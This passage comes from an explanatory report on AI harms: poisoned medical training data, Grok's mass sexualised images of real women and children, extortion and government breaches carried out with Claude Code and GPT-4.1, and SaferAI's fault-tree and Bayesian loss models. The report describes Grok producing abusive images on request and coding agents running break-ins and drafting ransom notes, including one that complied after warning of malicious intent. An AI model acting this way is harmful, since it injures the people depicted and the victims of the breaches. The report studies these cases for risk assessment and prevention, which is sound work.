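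An evaluator who finds a dangerous answer may not be able to tell where it came from. The model might have made the error up, or learned it from an honest but outdated page or from an attacker. Goh and colleagues add that hospitals may mistake the effects of poisoned training for an attack on the running system, and then look for the intruder in the wrong place. Bixonimania was easy to trace because its name appeared nowhere else, but a lie about a real drug would have no such marker.

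Attacks and failures are also harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (Simon Fraser University, 2026) reports that when researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. This is a failure if a clinic wrote its pages to attract patients and the chatbot treated the advertising as reliable, but it is data poisoning if the clinic wrote the same pages so that chatbots would repeat them. The patient gets the same advice in both cases, and perhaps only the clinic knows why it wrote the pages.

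Abtahi and colleagues suggest running several models from different companies and investigating when they disagree. They have not tested the idea, and it would work poorly if the models all drew on the same false pages, as three companies' chatbots apparently did with bixonimania. Goh and colleagues want developers to document where their training data came from, which would at least give investigators a starting point. A hospital has little influence over what a developer collects from the web, but it can control the guidelines that its tools look up. If it keeps an approved copy of each guideline and a log of every change, it can tell when someone has removed a warning and identify the patients who received advice while the warning was missing.

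## Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses. Unlike the damage from poisoned medical data, this harm happened in public, and no attacker had tampered with the system. The people in the photographs had not used Grok, and anyone with a picture online could become a target.

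### How the trend grew

Grok has been part of X since December 2024. Users can tag its account in a public conversation, and Grok replies in the same thread. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's own website in August 2025. Meanwhile, more and more users on X were replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress them.

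On 28 December Grok posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls. The apology was generated text, so it doesn't show that anyone at xAI had looked into the matter. Three days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

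### Why it was so easy

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps it used to take to make and share a sexual deepfake: finding a suitable tool, getting a photograph of the target, generating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and the offender could change his mind before publishing. On X, the photograph was often already posted, the offender asked for the fake in a reply to it, and Grok published the result.

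In AI Forensics' sample, 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies to other people's posts. Users did not need to jailbreak Grok or use stolen accounts like those used to make deepfakes through Microsoft's Azure service. Fedorczyk (2026), of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, notes that victims had raised concerns about the feature before the surge.

Grok typically refused to generate nude images but complied with requests for revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* (2026). This safeguard did little to protect a woman whose colleagues could see a fake image of her in a transparent bikini. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

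Many of the requests would have been easy to recognise. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) gathered 1,625 of them from a single hour on 7 January. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that more than half contained similar or repeated phrases, and argues that X could have blocked those phrases without affecting other uses. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which makes them look more alike than they were, but a crude filter would probably still have stopped many of them.

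Grok created the image, published it and showed it to the target's followers in a single reply, with no delay like the one that lets a bank hold a suspicious payment. Only X and xAI could have stopped the image before anyone saw it.

### Three million images, or 1.8 million

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that they classed 12,995 of these as sexualised, with the help of an AI tool. That share implies about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 overall.

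Conger and colleagues at the *New York Times* used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images. One model picked out pictures of women, and the other classified them as sexual or not. People then checked a selection.

| Source | Period of estimate | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65%, about 3 million |
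| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in "minimal attire" | 53% of 20,000 images; no total |

The two extra days explain little of the gap. If 65% of the newspaper's 4.4 million images were sexualised, the total would still be nearly 2.9 million. Most of the difference must come from who and what each team counted. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so women in minimal attire appeared in roughly 43% of its images. That is close to the newspaper's 41%, although the dates and definitions differ.

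The sample was large, so sampling error is tiny for the estimate of three million images. It matters more for the images of children, where 101 cases are consistent with a true total of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition is a bigger problem than sampling error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its figure includes pictures generated from text alone. It could also include bikini pictures that people requested of themselves, as Musk apparently did. Because one woman may also appear in dozens of images, three million is an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims.

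Much lower figures from the first days are not directly comparable with CCDH's. The detection company Copyleaks saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, as Indicator reported, while CCDH's total works out at 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and based it only on the images it observed in one stream, just as the surge was starting. None of these counts include images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

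### Who the images showed

Most of the targets were women. In CIR's hour of data, 1,168 requests concerned images of women and 457 concerned images of men. Of the requests about women, 98% were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men. Users tried to ridicule men more often than women, for instance by asking Grok to make them fat or dress them as a "terrorist".

Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March. They found that 86% of the abusive conversations targeted one person and that about 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney were the most frequent named targets, and Musk was also among the top names. Nearly a quarter of the targets seemed to be private individuals, but this is a rough estimate because the model's labels for people's public roles matched those of human reviewers only 52% of the time.

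Abuse of private individuals is growing elsewhere too. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) examined 24,105 fake sexual items on the anonymous message board 4chan. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of specialised sites. Some of that difference may reflect the choice of site, but the 4chan users evidently wanted pictures of people they knew.

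### From the image to the rest of her life

The first harm is that people lose control over how their bodies are shown in public. On 5 January, a woman replied "Immediately delete this" to a sexualised picture of herself. In another case, someone used Grok to turn a selfie a child had taken before school into a picture of her in a bikini.

Research on image-based sexual abuse suggests that the harm can go well beyond immediate distress. In an interview study with 75 participants, summarised by Fontana and colleagues, victims described a break in their social lives, isolation and a sense that their existence was under threat. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes victims of sexual deepfakes who suffer extortion, harassment, stalking and humiliation among people they know. Stalking is a particular danger because such images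 often circulate with identifying details.

Some of this research concerns genuine intimate pictures, and many of Grok's images were less explicit, so the typical effect may have been milder. On X the request usually appeared just above the picture, so readers could tell it was fake, but the picture could still humiliate the woman. Fontana and colleagues did not study what Grok's victims went through, and they name it as a subject for future work.

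A sexualised image threatens a woman's reputation more when someone copies it without the request that produced it, because a new employer or a relative may then take it for a real photograph. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* describes users who had Grok add well-known men, including Jeffrey Epstein, to already sexualised images. In at least one case a user tagged the woman in the posts, apparently to harass her, and she has since deleted her account.

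Victims who delete their accounts can lose income. Content creators, who earn their living by appearing online, were the largest group of targets in the study by Fontana and colleagues, at 25%. Politicians can't easily go offline either, and CCDH's sample included a sexualised image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Nobody seems to have measured how many victims lost work or income, so the claim that some did is based on inference and a few individual cases.

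Women who are never targeted can also be affected. CIR's analysts saw users respond to altered wedding pictures and professional portraits by asking why the woman had posted a photo of herself at all. Anyone reading these exchanges learns that no ordinary photograph is safe, and CIR warns that people may become too afraid to post one. That seems likely, but CIR gives no figures on how many people have become too afraid to post.

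CIR also says that being able to alter images so easily weakens trust in what people see online, but there is even less evidence for this. Grok's public replies probably deceived people less than the copies did. Large numbers of obvious fakes might even make readers more careful, though they could also help someone dismiss a genuine photograph as one of Grok's.

### Images that outlast the restrictions

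Restricting Grok did not remove the pictures it had already published. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget reports that even after X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct link.

Victims who asked X to remove images had mixed results. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported several images of herself, including one in which she was 14. X removed some and told her that others broke no rules, according to *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*, by the American campaign group NCOSE. In a 2024 audit of X described by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported images as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none within three weeks. When they reported images as copyright breaches, X removed them quickly.

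Once someone has saved a picture, they can upload it to a site that X doesn't control. Closing a large site may not help much. Cuevas and Ribeiro looked at three deepfake sites after MrDeepFakes, a major forum, closed and the US introduced the Take It Down Act, which targets the publication of such images and requires platforms to remove them. The output of all three sites stayed at or above the level a statistical model predicted if neither event had happened.

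People also kept making new images with Grok. Fontana and colleagues collected their data after both of X's main restrictions. X had refused their request for official access, so they used ten research accounts to gather two million public conversations. Grok had generated an image in about 51,000 of these, and the researchers could analyse 50,041. An AI model flagged likely abuse, and one person checked every flagged case. In 1,526 of the analysed conversations, or 3%, a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so some of those pictured may have consented.

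The 3% cannot be compared with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear and did not check what the user had asked for. The 3% does show that the restrictions did not stop all the abuse. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so X could have removed that share of the abuse in the sample by suspending their accounts. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the Grok platform.

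### Restrictions, blocks and lawsuits

X's first restriction, on 9 January, was to let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. Other users could still edit pictures, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). AI Forensics complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. CIR agreed that this turned abuse into a paid feature, but saw an advantage in subscribers being easier to trace through their billing details.

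On 14 January X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to stop users from generating such images where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule did not cover Grok's separate app and website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had found that people were using the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Apple and Google had removed similar apps from their stores, but by late January they had not removed Grok.

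Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three restored access by 1 February. The blocks put quick pressure on xAI but gave people in those countries limited protection, since a user abroad could still alter a photograph of a woman in Jakarta.

Regulators and courts have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Katten explains that British law treats AI images shared on a social network like any other user's post, while some standalone chatbots fall outside the rules. By 14 October Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).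 The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January, and that case was also undecided in early December. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. Police have pursued individual users as well as companies. By March, Irish police had 244 investigations connected with Grok, about half of them involving child sexual abuse material. French prosecutors had X's Paris offices searched in February.

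St. Clair sued xAI on 15 January. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued over sexual images that a Grok user had made from their pictures, and the city of Baltimore also sued. In June, the British MP Jess Asato brought a claim for misuse of private information. The allegations against xAI remain unproven. According to Vergnolle, they now include training Grok on child sexual abuse material and leaving out "industry-standard guardrails".

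Governments have also added new rules. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law before enforcing its existing ones.

### Misuse, negligence or harm by design

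X and xAI hold users responsible. An X spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Under xAI's terms, users "own and are responsible for" what Grok generates. X also says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

This argument is partly right. The users chose the victims and wrote the requests, and many of them probably broke the law. Their conduct was misuse, provided that xAI did not intend the harm. But the comparison with uploading is poor, because someone who uploads a deepfake has made or found it himself, whereas here the company's software made the image and its account posted it.

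AI Forensics calls the case "foreseeable misuse", because the system complied with simple requests and a single owner controlled both the chatbot and the network. CIR goes further and describes "undressing by design". Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

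The public evidence does not establish harm by design in CSET's sense, because it does not show that xAI meant to do damage. Spicy Mode shows that xAI wanted Grok to produce sexual pictures, but such pictures can be made without harming anyone. Musk's bikini picture encouraged people to treat the feature as a joke, but it was a picture of himself that he chose to share. If the prosecutors' suspicion proved correct, the case for harm by design would be much stronger.

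The evidence of negligence is stronger. Victims had complained before the surge. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its own service, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports assessed Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The most telling evidence is how fast the problem shrank once the company acted. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of Grok's images at the end of December and in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. X could presumably have made the same changes before the surge.

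No filter would have caught everything. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material. Fontana and colleagues note that many requests are for small changes, such as a different pose or fabric, that look innocent unless you see the photograph. These difficulties may explain why some abuse continued in March, but not why plain requests to undress strangers worked for weeks.

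The company's conduct in early January looks closer to recklessness. Musk publicly warned users about illegal content on 3 January, so by then he knew that people might be using Grok to make it. The tool stayed open to everyone for another six days, and X then began to charge for it. Internal records could show whether anyone proposed switching it off and, if so, who refused. The European Commission has ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

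## Extortion with a coding agent, and a model of the losses

Grok's pictures harmed women as soon as they appeared. Extortion usually takes longer because the offender has to steal something, threaten its owner and wait for an answer, which gives other people a chance to intervene. In 2025 and 2026, offenders used AI agents to speed up the early steps.

### Seventeen organisations in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an offender who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 unnamed organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

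Claude Code helped at every stage. It searched for vulnerable networks, assisted during the break-ins and worked on the malicious software. It then sorted the stolen files, used each victim's financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted a ransom note tailored to that victim. The offender had falsely told it that the work was authorised security testing.

In the notes, the offender demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, within 48 to 72 hours. The offender threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as ransomware does. Claude Code also drew up other ways to make money from each theft, such as selling the data to criminals or blackmailing the individuals named in it.

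Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid or what the attacks cost, and the ransom notes it prints are simulations. If all 17 organisations had received a demand in the stated range and paid it, the offender would have collected between $1.3 million and $8.5 million, but the true figure could be zero. These totals exclude the cost of investigating the break-ins and any harm to the people whose information was in the files.

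Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. By then the offender had taken the data. The offender broke into the victims' networks but not into Claude, so the case counts as misuse.

### Nine government bodies in Mexico

In a later case, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security found that someone had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government organisations. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* lists the federal tax authority, the National Electoral Institute and the state governments of Jalisco, Michoacán and Tamaulipas among those affected.

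The offender took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, civil registry files, government employees' credentials and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* also lists 15.5 million vehicle records with names, addresses and number plates. *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a blog post by the security company SOCRadar, reports that health data were stolen too.

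Claude warned the user about malicious intent but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a news report Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts. Its response supports Gambit's account of the misuse but does not confirm how much the offender stole.

The figure of 195 million is larger than Mexico's population of about 130 million. Mexico Business News notes that it covers companies and other entities as well as individuals, so it is not a count of people harmed. Gambit first said the activity lasted about a month, starting in December, but its fuller report in April extended the campaign to mid-February. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) still ends the theft in January.

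### When the harm began

These cases are a good test of Kato and colleagues' claim that misuse tends to hurt people only once the offender achieves his aim. An offender who has only asked Claude Code to look for weak networks has not yet hurt anyone. At that point Anthropic could still prevent all the harm by closing the account, and each organisation could protect itself by fixing the flaws in its network.

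The harm starts with the theft, before the thief has made any money. A patient loses control of a medical record when the thief copies it. Even if no ransom demand arrives, the hospital has to find out what the thief took, fix the security gaps and warn the people affected.

The threat then adds fear and a deadline. Managers in the August campaign had two or three days to decide whether to pay. Mercor, by comparison, needed about three months to tell its contractors which of their data an intruder had taken. The managers may therefore have had to decide without knowing what was in the files.

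Paying doesn't undo the theft either, because the victim can't check that the offender has deleted the data as promised. If the victim refuses to pay, the offender may publish the files or demand money from the people described in them. After a breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, a hacker blackmailed the patients and went to prison for it. In the August campaign, the danger to patients came from the contents of their records. Anthropic describes no interruption to treatment or emergency calls, perhaps because the offender left the victims' files usable.

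For the Mexican citizens, the answer depends on what the offender wanted. If the offender wanted only the records, copying them was enough, but if the plan was to sell them or commit fraud, most of the harm may still be to come. The public first heard of the breaches in late February, about two months after they began. Gambit held back its full report until 10 April to give the affected bodies more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The delay was probably sensible, since the details could have helped other intruders, but it meant citizens had to wait for the full report.

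The claim by Kato and colleagues therefore applies to the ransom much better than to the other losses. An offender who is never paid can still leave a hospital with a large bill and its patients at lasting risk.

### Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties

Engineers have drawn chains like these for decades, mainly to study accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a nuclear disaster by splitting it into smaller events. The 1975 study used two kinds of diagram.

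A fault tree starts from the event people want to avoid and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the event is the theft of a clinic's patient records. The thief needs a way in and needs the clinic's internal controls to fail, so an AND gate joins those two conditions. The way in could be a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw, so an OR gate joins those two possibilities.

In an example with invented numbers, a thief has a 10% chance of getting in with a password in a given year and a 20% chance of getting in through a flaw. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 10% + 20% − 2% = 28%. Subtracting the 2% avoids double-counting the cases in which both work. If the internal controls fail half the time, the chance of a theft is half of 28%, or 14%.

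An event tree starts from an event and traces what may happen next. Suppose that after the theft the clinic pays 30% of the time, and that the thief publishes the records 10% of the time if the clinic pays and 50% of the time if it refuses. The chance of publication is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 38%.

A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees, with the theft in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Multiplying the two trees' results gives about a 5% chance each year that the clinic's records are stolen and then published. The diagram also marks the barriers on each path. An AI developer's account rules and the clinic's software updates go on the left because they can prevent the theft, while help for patients who receive threats goes on the right.

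The nuclear study met heavy criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had also found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk of an accident, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year resulted from such events, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary by the non-profit SaferAI of its own work. The study's probabilities may have been poor, but mapping the chains of events had directed attention to the right kinds of events.

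Fault trees work best when engineers can list in advance how each part may fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that fault trees suit AI poorly, because a general-purpose system works in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to spot in its output. Misuse adds a difficulty that mechanical failure doesn't, because an attacker who finds one flaw repaired will try another.

### A calculation with invented numbers

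Analysts estimate the losses from a class of attacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt passes every step, and the loss from each success. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of passing every step | Successes | Loss at $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $10 million |
| AI doubles the success rate of one step | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | $20 million |
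| AI doubles the attempts as well | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | $40 million |

Two modest-looking improvements have quadrupled the loss, because the factors multiply. AI also helps an offender most at the steps where attacks usually fail. If the 5% comes from three steps with success rates of 25%, 40% and 50%, AI could double any one of those rates. But if one of the steps already worked 90% of the time, even perfect help with it would raise the total loss only from $10 million to about $11.1 million.

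Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the first row could be anything from $1.25 million to $80 million.

The calculation also leaves out how victims and offenders might react. If the victims spent money on better security and halved the success rate of another step, the $40 million loss would fall back to $20 million. Higher profits could also attract more offenders and raise the losses again.

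### SaferAI's nine scenarios

AI developers usually test what a model can do and add safeguards when it passes some threshold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that ability is only a source of risk. A test score does not measure how many people will suffer or how badly. The paper recommends adapting the engineers' tools, including bow-tie diagrams, to trace how ability leads to harm.

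Their colleagues at SaferAI tried this for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine scenarios, ranging from the diversion of a company's invoice payments by a lone amateur to espionage by a state. For each, they estimated the number of offenders, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

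They split the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, such as getting into a network and copying data out. They decided against a detailed tree for each target because networks differ too much for one network to represent the others, and because experts would have had to estimate far too many numbers.

Instead they used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Here the chance of passing each step depends on whether the attacker passed the previous one and on how capable the AI is. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the chance of passing them all:

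P(success) = P(step 1 | AI) × P(step 2 | step 1, AI) × P(step 3 | step 2, AI) × …

The loss model uses a benchmark score to represent the AI's ability. The benchmark is either Cybench, a set of security puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls such a score a key risk indicator, meaning a measurement that gives indirect evidence of risk.

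The published example concerns groups of about ten criminals who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. The inputs without AI are:

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Best guess | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

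With a 6.4% chance of success, the best guesses give 10 × 200 × 0.064 × about $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs are rough estimates. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten groups by starting with 700 ransomware affiliates and applying a series of assumed proportions. They had three estimates of the number of attempts (150, 350 and 400) and settled on 200. They publish their reasoning, so a critic can dispute a particular number.

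The model's average ransom of $165,000 assumes that only 30% of victims pay, and recovery accounts for about four-fifths of the total cost. If recovery costs the same whether or not the victim pays, more than half of the modelled loss falls on companies that never pay. The share might be smaller in the August campaign, because its victims did not have to restore locked files.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

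To estimate how AI changes these inputs, Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to take part, and nine agreed. The specialists estimated, for example, how likely a given kind of attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their disagreements and then answered again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses.

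This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the ransomware scenario alone, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

The AI available in late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The relative increase was largest for the lone amateur, because AI can write personalised emails and research their recipients. Which of the four inputs contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per offender.

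Expected losses fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts had suggested that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. The method may therefore explain part of the fall, and it would be unwise to conclude that AI makes spies less dangerous.

With late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' estimates of losses from ransomware against smaller companies run from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold range. The most likely value is about $103 million. It can't be compared with the $102 million estimate without AI to judge AI's effect, because the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the $102 million is a product of best guesses.

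The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. Some of the human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the starting figure without AI, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their numbers directly for decisions. This caution is especially warranted for the eight scenarios that no panel of human experts has estimated.

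### What the model leaves out

The benchmarks are a poor match for some inputs. Murray and colleagues tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because the benchmark includes cryptography puzzles, and they acknowledge the link is probably weak. They assume that offenders get past all safeguards and that defenders do not improve. They have not yet tested the results against real incidents.

Each step in the model either succeeds or fails, and one failure ends the attack. The August offender locked none of the victims' files, so the attack would count as a failure in the ransomware scenario. The campaign better fits another of the nine scenarios, in which a very small group steals data from an organisation such as a healthcare provider and threatens to release it.

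The published calculation includes two costs, the ransom and the recovery, and both fall on the company under attack. It omits harm to patients and citizens, so the model could help an insurer more than a health ministry. Murray and colleagues chose dollars as a common unit and acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that so many small estimates were worth making. He suggested describing the AI model to experts and asking them directly how much damage it would cause, so that they could account for things the formula omits, such as many criminals taking up a profitable kind of attack. He also suspected that agreement on narrow questions hides disagreement about the total.

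SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may have different attacks in mind. It added that defenders could not learn from a single total which step to strengthen. For example, its ransomware scenario suggests that late-2025 AI made it easier for attackers to gain higher privileges on a machine, so spreading to other machines became the harder step. SaferAI would like to try both methods on the same question. Comparing the answers with later losses would do more to settle the disagreement than further argument, but companies would first have to report those losses.

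Other groups are working on the same problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes Bayesian networks. In July 2026 the research organisation GovAI published *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which models how AI might help people build self-spreading, data-destroying programs like WannaCry and NotPetya. It notes that few published models explain how an AI's hacking ability leads to harm.

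### What the offender could have done without AI

In the invented example, losses rose by $30 million. AI caused the whole increase only if the offenders would otherwise have carried on as before. Without AI, some might have hired an accomplice or bought ready-made tools. AI's marginal contribution is the difference between the actual losses and those that would have occurred without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

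The number of victims suggests that AI's contribution to the August 2025 extortion was large. SaferAI estimates that a group of ten criminals working without AI makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds in about 13. The August offender apparently reached 17 organisations in a month. The comparison is rough, because stealing data takes fewer steps than a full ransomware attack and Anthropic presumably chose to publicise a striking case. But it fits the view of Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, he said that one person could now do what might once have taken a team, and that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

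Other details suggest a smaller contribution from AI. The offender gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, so they probably already knew how to carry out such an attack. Criminals were also extorting people with stolen data long before coding agents existed, as the Ashley Madison and Vastaamo cases show. AI seems to have saved this offender a great deal of labour, but there is less reason to think it made a new kind of crime possible.

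The Mexican case looks similar. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026), the attacker combined manual work with AI and so moved through the networks much faster. Live Science attributes the attack to a small group, so it is harder to judge from this case how much one person can do with AI. The attack exploited at least 20 security flaws, and fixing them would have hindered an intruder with or without AI.

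The offender used two companies' models, and might have done more of the work with GPT-4.1 if Anthropic's had refused every request. One developer's safeguards can therefore prevent less harm than AI added in total, unless other developers have similar safeguards.

AI may also make it harder to judge how dangerous offenders are from their skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared a year of real attacks with the MITRE catalogue. They write that the patterns challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. This is a problem for SaferAI's scenarios, which sort offenders by skill and resources, because an amateur with a good agent may belong in a higher group than their own abilities suggest.

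SaferAI's results give only limited support to the idea that AI lets criminals move up to bigger targets. Its ransomware scenarios show little sign of this, although AI increased the number of attackers who go after large infrastructure such as electricity networks.

A leaked record harms the patient just as much whether or not the thief needed AI, but the answer affects who could have prevented the leak. If AI contributed little, the hospital's security was the better place to intervene. But Anthropic could have protected all 17 organisations at once if AI was what let one person attack that many in a month.

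### How quickly the numbers age

SaferAI's figures for AI ability date from October 2025. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. Leading models in early 2025 solved about 20%, and Murray and colleagues used 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their baseline figures without AI come largely from the two or three years before criminals used AI widely. Ransomware is also changing for reasons unrelated to AI, as gangs break up and victims become less willing to pay.

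By July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) was recalculating the losses for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It assumes that AI brings extra attempts by attackers below state level, and that these succeed more often than ordinary ones, as in the last row of the invented table. It assumes little change for states, whose operations depend on rare access, patience and secrecy. The aim is to find out whether any release conditions would keep the added losses below a legal benchmark of $1 billion.

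The recalculation expresses the extra attempts as a fraction of the attacks made without AI, so an error in that older count carries over into the new result. The chosen model was also becoming outdated, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5 the month before.

New benchmark scores may not be enough to keep the estimates current. The commenter who questioned SaferAI's method thought such scores were weak evidence of Mythos Preview's likely effect, and SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation. It is now adding other evidence, including tests on simulated company networks and records of real incidents. The list of steps in an attack should stay accurate longer than the numbers attached to them, so a developer deciding whether to release a model in December 2026 could still use SaferAI's diagram but would need new estimates for almost everything in it.

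## Stolen access to working AI tools: the Azure OpenAI and Binance cases

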